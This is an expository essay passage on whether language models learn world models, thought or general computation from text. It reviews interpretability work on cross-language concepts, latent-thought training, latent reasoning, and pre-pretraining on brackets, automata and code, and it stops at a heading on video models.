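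A 2025 study of Othello networks by Vafa and colleagues shows why predicting text can fall short of producing a model of what the text describes. When the researchers trained some of the networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Next-token prediction does less to make a network distinguish two boards if the same moves are legal on both, so the network can treat them as nearly the same until a new task depends on the difference.

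Whether a network has a model or a set of rules can also be a matter of degree. In one test, Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label and trained their networks on 100 examples. Their transformer, which had already been trained on moves, was no better than one that hadn't at giving the same answer for the same board. But on a more natural task, judging whether black or white had more discs, training on moves raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. The transformer had evidently learned a good deal about the board, but not in a form it used for every new task.

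The lookup table for noughts and crosses is a problem for any definition based on behaviour, because it would pass every test of consistency but is only a list of separate rules. Such a table is possible only because the game is tiny. No network could store a separate answer for every route through Manhattan or every story about a kitchen, so if a network stays consistent across a large and varied set of new cases, it probably has something more compact than a list. The best evidence would combine both kinds of test, showing that the network answers consistently in unfamiliar situations and that editing a representation inside it changes those answers in the right way.

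## Whether training on text recovers the thinking behind it

A coherent model should treat a situation the same way whatever language describes it. "The glass broke" and "le verre s'est cassé" have no words in common, so a network that responds to both in the same way must represent something besides the words. On the thought account, this could be a concept that the writers share. If people everywhere think in mentalese, as Fodor believed, English and French text are translations of one inner language, and a network trained on both might reconstruct part of it. But the world account also predicts shared concepts, because English and French writers describe the same kinds of events.

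Thinking has steps as well as concepts, and writers leave out most of the steps. If text is good training material because it reflects thinking, restoring the missing steps should make it better.

### From "fleur" to "flower"

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in a list called the token's activations. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary by multiplying the activations, position by position, with that token's own list of numbers and adding up the results. The higher a token's score, the more likely the network is to produce it next. The *logit lens* is a technique that computes these scores from a middle layer's activations, as if that layer were the last one.

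Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", so the correct continuation was the Chinese character for "flower". In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no clear leading word in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70 it showed the English word "flower", though the prompt contained no English. The Chinese character ranked first only in the last ten layers.

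Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama-2 represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They do not conclude that the model translates the French into English, thinks in English, and then translates the answer into Chinese, because much of the activation in these layers has little to do with choosing the next word.

A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose activations have only two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for the language. The English word has the list (3, −1) and the Chinese word (2, 2). A middle layer with the activations (2, 0) represents the concept and has no preference for either language. Its scores are

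English: 2 × 3 + 0 × (−1) = 6

Chinese: 2 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 4,

so the lens shows the English word. If later layers raise the second number to 2, the scores become 4 and 8, and the Chinese word wins. The logit lens can answer only in words, so it may show English where the network is using no language at all.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared activations directly by running 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through four language models. The activations for a sentence and its translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. The hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory that one brain region, the hub, combines information from separate regions, such as those for sight and hearing.

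They also found that the language of the middle layers depends on the training text. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English sentences passed through a stage where the lens showed Chinese words. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mixture, the lens mostly showed meaningless symbols, although translations still had similar activations. So whatever these models share between languages does not require English.

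A translation has the same topic as the original, and an unrelated sentence usually doesn't, so a network that represented only the topic could pass this test. Wu and colleagues used a harder test with sums. In Llama-3, the activations for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with other values. No number appears in both expressions, so the network must have computed something about their values. But it may have computed only their rough size, since most of the sums with different values were probably much larger or smaller than eight.

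### Changing the concept

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported similar overlap in one of the company's Claude models. Many of the same features (patterns of activation that each stand for one concept) became active whether the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese.

Overlap alone doesn't show that a model uses the shared concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, tests whether it does by changing the concept and observing the answer. The paper introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which gives a direction in each layer's activations for every token. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would alter each token's score, both immediately and later in the text, and average the results over a thousand prompts. Moving the activations in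 the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" at some point. Unlike the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it stored information in the same form as the final layer, the Jacobian lens corrects for differences between layers.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. The researchers then replaced the directions for those words with the directions for "long" and "longer", and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

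The model's output therefore depends partly on the shared representation. But the experiment can't show whether the model was using English or a concept that lies close to English. In the toy example, the English word's direction (3, −1) points mostly along the concept, so swapping that direction would also change the concept.

The same method can reveal steps that a model takes without writing them down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

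The researchers found that swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about a sixth of the network's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the spider before it works out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "eight", the two swaps should take effect at the same layers.

However, much of what a model does doesn't depend on these representations. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at each token. The model still predicted most ordinary text much as before, but in the strongest version of the experiment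 its accuracy on questions like the one about spiders fell almost to zero. If these representations are the model's closest equivalent to deliberate thought, a large part of predicting text requires little deliberate thought.

### Concepts without a grammar

A stock of shared concepts isn't yet a language of thought, which also needs reusable symbols and a syntax.

There is fairly good evidence for reusable symbols. In prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, the Anthropic researchers swapped the model's representation of France for that of China. Each answer changed to the correct one for China, so several different operations could use one representation. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.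 This is much less systematic than Fodor took human thought to be, although some of the failures may come from the lens, which has directions only for single-token concepts.

The evidence for syntax is much weaker. Suppose that one of three people, Anna, Ben and Carl, pushes another. There are six possible events but only three possible pairs of people, so a list of the concepts involved is one bit short of identifying the event. "Anna", "push" and "Ben" could mean that Anna pushed Ben or that he pushed her. The Jacobian lens produces this kind of list. The researchers acknowledge this and say the model may well arrange its concepts in a richer grammar that the lens can't detect.

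Language models can usually say who pushed whom, so they must represent the difference somehow. In one of the paper's examples, Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and 21, then 42 and then 49 ranked highest in the lens at successively later layers. The numbers 4, 17, 2 and 7 alone don't determine 49, because arranging them differently can give another result, so the model must also have used the order and the brackets.

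But a model can follow a structure once without having one syntax for every subject. A convincing test would find what in the model marks Anna as the one who pushes and Ben as the one pushed, swap the two roles, and check that the model now predicts that Anna has the bruise. The same swap would also have to work for "Ben taught Carl" and in other languages. Until such a test succeeds, cross-language features are evidence of shared content but little evidence of a shared grammar of thought.

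### Shared minds or a shared world

Shared content can be explained by the world that the texts describe, without involving minds. Every language has words for big and small because things differ in size, and it would make sense for a network that learned about sizes from English and Chinese text to use one representation for both. The bias towards English is compatible with this explanation, because it shows that the make-up of the training text affects the representations, but not that English speakers' way of thinking does.

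It is also unclear whose minds a model would recover. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner calls language models trained only on text "agent smoothies" because they blend the words of an enormous number of people with different perspectives and knowledge. He points out that such models can be pushed into defending one opinion and then its opposite, which few individuals would do. A blend of many writers might keep the concepts they share but lose how any one of them connected those concepts. That would fit Taniguchi's view that text records a community's understanding better than Levine's view that a model reconstructs the human mind.

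False beliefs would make a better test than sizes. For example, some people believe that flowing glass thickens old window panes. Because this is false, a model's representation of the belief can't come from how glass behaves. Researchers could look for a representation that is active when the model reads text by people who hold the belief in English, French and Chinese. They could then remove it and check whether the model stops predicting that these writers will blame flowing glass but still answers correctly when asked if glass flows. Passing both checks would show that the model represents what writers think separately from what is true. None of the cross-language experiments described here tried this, since they used translations, sums and plain facts, on which writers' beliefs match the world.

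### Writing down the missing thoughts

The second part of the thought account, that text leaves out valuable steps, is easier to test because researchers can put steps back in. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats web text as the compressed result of a much longer process of thinking. One of its examples is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark that "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". The remark makes little sense without the thought behind it, which is that caterpillars gather nutrients and turn them into a butterfly, much as people gathered the knowledge that went into GPT-4.

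Their method has five steps:

1. Split each document into passages of about eight sentences.
2. Ask a capable language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage.
3. Put this "thought" either before or after the passage, chosen by the toss of a coin, with markers that separate it from the original text.
4. Train a smaller model on the result by ordinary next-token prediction.
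5. When testing the model, let it write a thought between the same markers before it answers.

The model learns two skills because a coin toss decides whether the thought Z comes before or after the passage X. When Z comes first, the model trains on p(Z) × p(X | Z), which corresponds to thinking of something and then writing it. When Z comes second, it trains on p(Z | X), which corresponds to reading something and working out the thought behind it.

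The experiment used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Every version in the table trained on about eight billion tokens, counting repeats. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| About 17 times as many different pages, with no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
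| Pages rewritten by GPT-4o-mini with reasoning included | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Thoughts mixed in at random, away from their passages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Thoughts next to their passages | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Much of the gain from 5.7% to 25.4% on MATH may come from GPT-4o-mini, which is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama and passes on some of what it knows in every thought it writes. The gain is therefore weaker support for the thought account than its size suggests. The rewritten pages also contain GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, and they account for about 14 of the 20 points. The last two rows of the table are a better guide to the value of connecting a thought with the text it explains, which added three points on MATH and 13 on GSM8K.

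Ruan and colleagues also reduced the role of the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini wrote thoughts for a starting set of 240 million tokens, and after that the small model wrote its own. For each passage it wrote four candidates, and each candidate received the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X),

where p(Z, X) is the probability of the thought and the passage together, and q(Z | X) is how likely the model was to propose that thought after reading the passage. The researchers picked one candidate at random, in proportion to the weights.

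The thought behind "He moved the glass to the shelf" might be that the table was tilted, or that he was fond of shelves. Suppose the model finds the two thoughts equally plausible in advance and proposes them equally often, but the first makes the passage five times as probable. The first then has five times the weight, so sampling by weight picks it five times out of six. Dividing by q, the probability of proposing a thought, keeps a thought from being picked just because the model proposes it often.

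The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write a better set, and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and beat those of models given the same amount of training on the original pages. This is the more impressive result, since the small model wrote each new round of thoughts. Choosing among more candidates also helped. Scores on GSM8K fell over the rounds unless the model had extra practice on that kind of problem. The researchers suspect that training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding ordinary language. They used one small model and mostly mathematical text, so we don't know how well the method works for history or fiction.

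The method doesn't check whether the added thoughts match the writer's. It gives more weight to thoughts that help predict the passage, and for a passage of mathematics these tend to be facts and derivations. In one example, a web page tells readers to shift their data to an average of zero, and the added thought explains what goes wrong if they don't. That explanation is about statistics and could have come from a textbook. The experiment therefore shows that text leaves out useful steps, which is consistent with all three accounts. To support the thought account in particular, researchers could record people thinking aloud as they write and compare those recordings with equally correct explanations that nobody had in mind.

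### Why intermediate steps help

It is puzzling that writing out steps helps a model, because the steps give it no new information. Ben Prystawski and colleagues proposed in 2023 that steps help because training text tends to mention related things together, and the steps let the model connect things that never appeared together in that text.

Take a chain of three facts:

table tilted → glass falls → floor wet

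In a hypothetical example, half of the tables are tilted. A glass falls from 90% of the tilted tables and 10% of the level ones. The floor is wet in 80% of cases where the glass fell and 20% of cases where it didn't. Some training texts mention the table and the glass, and others mention the glass and the floor, but none mentions both the table and the floor.

A model now has to say how likely the floor is to be wet if the table is tilted. If it answers directly, it has no examples to go on, and the best it can do is to give the overall frequency of wet floors, which is 50%. If it first writes down whether the glass fell, it has met each step before. It writes that the glass fell 90% of the time, so the chance that it goes on to say the floor is wet is

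0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%,

which is correct. The calculation works because the table affects the floor only through the glass.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce this kind of error for a simple chain. When they trained language models on samples from larger networks of variables, the steps helped only when the samples grouped variables that directly affect one another. Similarly, writing down the linking fact helped in Abreu and colleagues' experiment on combining two experts' facts.

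The explanation doesn't require the steps to be human ones, because the middle step is useful whatever the reason text mentions tables with glasses and glasses with floors. The reason may be that people connect these things in thought, or simply that causes and effects tend to happen in the same place.

A model also doesn't need to write out the steps. Claude can work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has without writing "spider". When Anthropic researchers suppressed the word directions inside Sonnet 4.5, its accuracy on GSM8K fell much less if it could write out its working than if it had to answer immediately. Written steps seem to replace work that the model would otherwise have to do internally.

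### Reasoning without words

If written steps are useful only for storing intermediate results, words may not be the best way to store them. Each token Llama-2 writes is one of 32,000 possibilities, so it carries at most about 15 bits. The activations used to choose that token consist of at least 4,096 numbers, and most of the information in them is lost when the model outputs a single token.

In 2024 Hao and colleagues proposed a way to keep it, called Coconut. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes how Coconut and a related method, CODI, work. An ordinary model turns its final activations into a word and then reads that word as its next input. These models skip the word and feed the activations straight back in:

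activations → next input → new activations → next input → …

After a fixed number of such steps, the model switches back to words to give its answer. Coconut trains a model by gradually replacing the written steps in its training examples with vectors, the lists of numbers it feeds back into itself. CODI trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into such vectors.

Coconut's training has a parallel in child psychology. Children often talk to themselves during difficult tasks, such as tying their shoes. According to Buckner, the psychologist Jean Piaget thought this was a dead end, while Lev Vygotsky thought it helped children direct their attention and remember what came next. In Vygotsky's account, the speech fades to a mutter and then becomes silent, but continues to help adults think. This inner speech is still made of words, though, whereas Coconut's vectors don't have to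 resemble words at all.

If models reasoned as well in vectors as in sentences, natural language would be convenient for reasoning but not necessary. The results so far are discouraging for Coconut and CODI. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites several studies in which removing the vectors from either method made little difference to accuracy, especially on logic problems. In another study it cites, replacing Coconut's vectors for one question with those for a different question also had little effect, which suggests that the model was hardly using them. With the method the paper itself proposes, setting the vectors to zero does lower accuracy. So vectors can carry useful reasoning, but a model trained to produce them may learn to answer without them.

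A more favourable result is harder to interpret. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that a small classifier could read the sequence of vectors in one such model and predict whether its reasoning was correct. The predictions improved as the classifier received more of the steps. But the classifier is only a probe, and the model may never use the difference it detects. For instance, the classifier might be detecting whether a problem is easy or hard, which would help it predict correctness because models get more of the easy ones right.

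There is also some evidence that models trained on text depend on representations closely tied to words, even when they write nothing down. For questions like the one about the spider, the Anthropic researchers split the full activation pattern for the unspoken concept into two parts. One part, made up of word directions, was only 10% to 15% of the pattern. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. This fits the view that language is a medium of thought, at least for these models. But they have been trained to produce words, and a representation that leads easily to a word is bound to be useful for that.

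Coconut and CODI can't show that language is unnecessary for learning to reason, however well they perform, because both learn from reasoning written out in words. A stronger test would need a model that learned to reason in vectors without ever training on written steps.

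## Whether training on text teaches general computation

Researchers can test how much the content of text matters by removing the facts from the training and measuring how much of the benefit remains. They don't need to build a model that reasons without language. Little of the benefit should remain if the world account is right, and most of it should remain if the narrow program account is right.

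Some researchers take a model trained on text and give it other kinds of data, such as images or strings of bits, for which most of the facts it has learned are useless. Others first train a model on data with structure but no facts, such as strings of brackets, and measure whether it then learns faster from text.

### A frozen language model

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu and colleagues (2021) froze nearly all the weights of a GPT-2 model already trained on text. They then trained only the input and output layers, the numbers that mark each item's position, and some scaling factors inside the network. The tasks included computing with numbers, classifying images and predicting how proteins fold. The frozen model did about as well as networks trained from scratch on each task, and Lu and colleagues suggested that the model had learned something close to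 general-purpose computation from text.

Later in 2021, Danielle Rothermel and colleagues found that the comparison was flawed because the original experiments had not properly tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and strongly affects how well a network trains. After careful tuning, models that had trained on text matched or beat models trained from scratch, but only if the researchers let all of the weights change. So training on text gave the network a good starting point for learning other tasks, but not the ability to do them without further training. That starting point need not contain any operations, since the weights might simply be a convenient size for further training.

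### Pictures and sounds without training

Delétang and colleagues, who compressed Wikipedia with Llama 2, also used Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion weights trained mostly on text, to compress small patches of photographs and short pieces of recorded speech. They did not change any of its weights. Chinchilla compressed the photographs to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. As with text, the figures for Chinchilla leave out the size of the model.

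It would be a mistake to conclude that Chinchilla had learned from text what photographs look like. A predictor can do well on unfamiliar data by adapting to it as it goes along. Suppose a recording is 2,048 bytes long and uses only 16 of the 256 possible byte values, equally often and in no predictable order. A simple rule gives each value the probability

(times it has appeared so far + 1) / (bytes so far + 256).

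The first byte takes 8 bits, because all 256 values are equally likely. By the end, the rule assigns most of the probability to the 16 values in use, and a byte takes about 4.2 bits. The average is 4.5 bits, so the recording shrinks to about 57% of its size, even though the rule contains no information about sound.

Much of Chinchilla's success probably comes from adaptation of this kind, though with better rules, such as expecting each value to be close to the last one. Its weights stay fixed, so it must have learned how to adapt during training. This supports the program account, because counting and copying work on any material. But both operations are very simple, and gzip also adapts to whatever file it receives, using rules that a programmer wrote. Training on text doesn't guarantee even this much, since small transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia made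 the images and speech larger.

### Why text teaches learning from examples

Adapting to a photograph is a form of in-context learning, as is GPT-3's use of solved examples. Nobody designed language models to learn this way, and researchers have proposed several explanations of how training on text produces this ability.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a language model infers the task behind a prompt the way it infers other latent variables, such as a document's topic. Suppose a prompt contains "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", and the model assigns equal probability to two tasks, naming capitals and naming largest cities. Both examples fit both tasks, so for "Brazil" the model should give Brasília and São Paulo a 50% probability each. Adding "Australia: Canberra" rules out largest cities, and the probability of Brasília rises to 100%.

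According to this theory, examples select a task that the model has already learned. That is good evidence that models infer latent variables, but the variable could be a fact about the world, a writer's intention or a procedure. The theory therefore fits all three accounts. It also doesn't explain how the model learned to list capitals.

In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues pointed instead to how words are distributed. Many words are bursty, meaning that they are rare overall but appear many times in one document, like the name of a character in a novel. A model can't learn much about the name in advance, so it has to learn what it needs from the earlier pages. Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared when the characters came in bursts and included many rare ones. The same data didn't produce it in recurrent networks,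 an older design, so the architecture also matters.

Their experiment used no sentences, which supports the claim that a model can learn a general operation, here looking up what followed an earlier item, without facts about the world. It counts against the narrow program account in another way, because a novel that keeps repeating a character's name neither states nor shows a procedure.

In 2024, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed the theory that best supports the program account. They looked for parallel phrases, which follow the same pattern within one passage, as in "the glass fell and broke" and "the plate slipped and cracked". They found them by checking whether training a model on one phrase made it better at predicting the other. Removing such phrases from the training text reduced the accuracy of in-context learning by 51%, compared with 2% for removing text at random. Accuracy still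 dropped when they excluded simple repetitions of the same words.

This is close to the test of removing procedures from the training text. A pair of parallel phrases applies the same pattern to different material, like two solved examples in a prompt, but few of these phrases are recipes or worked exercises. The result suggests that ordinary prose also teaches operations. That makes the program account broader, but harder to distinguish from the claim that models learn whatever patterns text contains.

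### Brackets before English

If text teaches operations that don't depend on facts, a model should be able to learn some of them without text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of brackets before training them on English, an approach called pre-pretraining.

In a string such as "([{}])", every closing bracket matches the most recent one still open. English has similar links between words, as in "the glasses on the table by the window are full", where the verb has to agree with "glasses", not with the nearer nouns. In k-Shuffle Dyck, the version that worked best, pairs of brackets can also cross, as in "([{])}".

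Hu and colleagues first used a model with 160 million weights, then one with a billion. They trained the larger model on about 30 million tokens of brackets, then on ordinary web text. After 1.10 billion tokens in total, it reached the same loss as a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text alone, a saving of 33%. Each token of brackets therefore replaced about 17 tokens of English.

With the smaller model, the researchers checked what was responsible:

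- Random strings made the model worse at English than no first stage at all, so the gain didn't come from just any early practice.
- Strings that repeat themselves, such as "123123", didn't help either.
- Imitation strings, in which single symbols, pairs and triples were as common as in the real ones but the brackets didn't have to match, helped less than the real strings.
- Too much training on brackets was harmful, and the best amount was the smallest they tried.

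Hu and colleagues also looked for the operation inside the network. Transformers move information between positions using components called attention heads. The researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets, then trained the whole model on English. Afterwards, that half alone predicted English better than randomly chosen halves. The model had evidently reused some of what it learned from brackets.

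### Learning from random programs

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, went further and used data not designed to resemble language. He fed random characters through a small neural network with random weights and trained a transformer on the output, using a new random network for each batch of strings.

Bloem argues that a model can learn something useful from the output of random programs, even though, by the data processing inequality, computation can't add information to random noise. He says good training data needs structure more than information. In an example he borrows, a monkey hitting the keys of a typewriter will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but a monkey programming a computer should get there sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them. The output of random programs contains repetitions and other patterns,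 some of which also appear in real data.

The theory behind this starts with a mixture m that gives each possible source of data c a probability p(c). For any text x,

m(x) ≥ p(c) × p(x | c).

If the mixture assigns the true source a probability of 1/1,024, its total log loss on a text is at most 10 bits higher than the true source's, however long the text is.

This shows why random programs could teach a model to adapt to many kinds of data, and why they can't replace text. A source containing a billion bits of facts about geography and history would have a probability of roughly 1 in 2 to the power of a billion, so the penalty could be a billion bits. The model would have to learn all those facts from the text it is given. The guarantee holds for the mixture itself, which a real transformer only approximates.

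Bloem tested his transformer on six simple datasets without further training. It predicted all six better than chance, and larger models did better. On some datasets, but not all, it beat a statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it. Models trained on random computation also learned faster when he later trained them on real data.

### The argument over cellular automata

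In 2026 researchers began to test these ideas on larger models. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as copying and sorting, which are as close as training data gets to pure procedure. Up to 20 million tokens of these tasks improved training on 655 million to 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary data. Models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, trained on up to 10 billion tokens, also improved.

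In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models first on grids of symbols that change step by step, and then on text. In a cellular automaton, one rule sets each cell's next symbol from the cells around it. The rules in this study were small random neural networks. To predict the next grid well, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. In models with 400 million weights or more, first training on 164 million tokens of these grids improved how well they later predicted text by up to 6% and made training up to 1.6 times as fast. The grids also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of good text.

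Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* and at first got a similar result. Training on grids lowered perplexity (2 to the power of the loss in bits per token) by 5.4%, which saves about 0.08 bits per token. They then changed the spread of the random numbers that represent each token before training starts. This change alone improved the model that had never trained on grids by 9.0%, or about 0.14 bits per token. With the same change, the model that had trained on grids was no better than the one that hadn't. Training on grids had apparently been making up for poorly chosen starting weights.

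Stern and colleagues also found that a first stage of training on brackets and grids did help in some conditions. Even with the best starting weights, it improved the prediction of English in a model with 336 million weights when only 50 or 100 million tokens of English followed, which is roughly as much language as a person might learn from. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

In those tests, the first stage was added to the training on text. When it instead took computing time away from text, it never did better than using all of that time on text. This was true even with only 100 million tokens of text, when the alternative was to train on the same text repeatedly. It was also true in the largest run, which trained a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens.

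Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion with models of 500 million to 7 billion weights. Training briefly on brackets first improved the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense in most of their comparisons. The same number of extra steps on ordinary text made little difference, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. With 3 billion weights, a model that started with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while one that didn't scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore report that starting with brackets saves at least 21 billion tokens for about 1% more computation. That saving corresponds to only 1.5 points, because scores rise slowly by that stage. At 7 billion weights the average gain was 0.6 points.

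The two teams measured different things, so their results can both be right. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues measured test scores and don't claim that prediction improved. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights, the change that removed the gain from grids. It would be premature to rely on the saving of 21 billion tokens before someone varies the starting weights in their larger models.

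They also disagree with Hu and colleagues about what the brackets teach. If brackets taught grammar, models trained on them should get better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they didn't reliably do so. The models did get better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Brackets and grids both require a model to find one particular earlier item, and both raised test scores by a little over a point at 3 billion weights. A task that required deleting repeated symbols, turning "1 2 2" into "1 2", lowered the average score by 7.2 points. The researchers suggest this is because the task requires only a record of which symbols have appeared, not where they were, but that is still a guess based on one harmful task.

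Learning an operation isn't enough to help a model with text, since learning to delete duplicates doesn't help. Models seem to carry over mainly the ability to find something earlier in the context, which is useful but much narrower than general computation. Even this ability may not last, since Stern and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting brackets and grids as soon as they moved on to English. Mixing the brackets or grids in throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve the models' English.

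None of this refutes the program account, because text without its facts would still contain recipes, arguments and definitions, which strings of brackets lack. A fairer test would use text that kept these and scrambled only the facts.

### What code adds

Computer code is a natural source of procedures, and developers usually include plenty of it in training. To find out what it contributes, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained models with 374 million weights on different mixtures of code and English. They used two designs:

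- In the *competitive* design, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less English. Code made up between 0% and 90% of the mixture.
- In the *additive* design, every model got 132 billion tokens of English, and the researchers added up to the same amount of code. They compared these models with others that had the same total amount of training but only on English.

In the competitive design, code replaces some of the English text, which shows whether the code is more useful than the English it replaces. However, any harm could come from losing that English. The additive design avoids this problem by adding code while keeping all the English.

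In both designs, code improved arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. In the competitive design, the benefit peaked when code was 40% to 50% of the mixture. Code also helped models turn sentences into logical formulas. For example, the formula for "a hedgehog ate the cake" marks the hedgehog as the eater. The hardest examples put familiar phrases in positions where they hadn't appeared in the task's training data. On a simplified version of these, the trend lines rose by about 15 percentage points in the competitive design and 17 in the additive one as code went from none of the mixture to all of it. These figures extend the trend beyond the data, because no model trained on code alone. The formulas were about equally well formed with and without code, so learning to balance brackets alone doesn't explain the improvement.

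Training on code made models worse at general knowledge, at working out what a speaker implies, and at finding the meaning that related words share. It also made them worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, for example changing "our vultures admired her walrus" to "her walrus was admired by our vultures". Across a broad set of other tasks, code improved the best results and made results more varied, but the average improvement in multiple-choice scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

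The passive sentences are a problem for the program account. Turning an active sentence into a passive one is as much an operation as translating it into a formula, and both require the model to keep track of who did what to whom. Code helped when the answer looked like code and hurt when the answer was English, even when models had just as much English to learn from. If code taught operations that work on any material, it should have helped with both. The models were small, though, and Petty and colleagues note that their results can't show how code affects abilities that appear only at larger scales. Code also contains comments in English, so it isn't free of facts. Han and colleagues found that code prepares models to reason about pictures, which suggests that some of what code teaches carries over to other material.

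### Finding the shortest program

General computation includes finding a procedure as well as running one. The universality proofs show that a transformer can run any program it receives, but not that it can find the program that produced some data.

*The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures this ability directly by giving a model a sequence and asking for the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. The length of that program is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the 128 even numbers from 0 to 254 take up 128 bytes at one byte each, but the Python expression `list(range(0, 256, 2))` produces them in 22 characters. Gzip saves nothing here, because no number repeats. No method can find the shortest program for every sequence, but anyone can check whether a program is correct and how long it is.

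Some of the test sequences came from audio, text and human DNA, and others were generated by simple random programs. On the generated sequences, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program 44.7% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 33.3%. Even GPT-4o's correct programs were on average 1.65 times as long as the sequence compressed with gzip. Because simple programs had generated these sequences, a short program usually existed, but the models had failed to find it. Common mistakes included repeating a number too many or too few times.

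GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 54.2% of the text sequences, but a program can be correct without finding any pattern if it simply lists the whole sequence. When Yoran and colleagues examined a sample of correct programs for natural data, more than 95% only listed the sequence. Failing to copy 128 numbers correctly is a clearer fault than failing to find a shorter program for a short piece of audio, since part of the audio is noise that no program can shorten.

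Yoran and colleagues also trained models for the task on a million generated sequences and the programs that produced them. The larger model, with 8 billion weights, wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new generated sequences, and its programs were little more than half the length of the gzip versions. It had an advantage over models writing Python because it used a small language designed for such sequences, with a compact code for storing the programs. On natural sequences of 128 bytes, it was right at most one time in a thousand, so it had learned to find programs like those it trained on but not programs in general.

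This fits poorly with the program account, since GPT-4o and Llama had trained on enormous amounts of text and code and still often missed rules that a person could describe in a sentence. But all of these models date from 2024, and models have become much better at programming since, so the scores don't set a limit on what models can do in 2026. A high score from a current model would also be hard to interpret, because developers now reward models for writing programs that work, in addition to training them on text.

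## Whether text does what video and images cannot

Training a model without text is another way to find out what text contributes. Rothschild claims that only language-trained AI reasons well across many subjects. A video model that did so without a language model or any language-based training would refute this claim. It would have to combine different kinds of knowledge in one inference. For example, to continue a video of a child reaching for a glass on a tilted table, it would have to account for both the slope and what the child wants.

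That condition is hard to meet, because language can get into a video model in several ways. The training videos may have captions, one component may have learned to match pictures with words, and users may type instructions that a language model then rewrites.

### A video model that solves mazes

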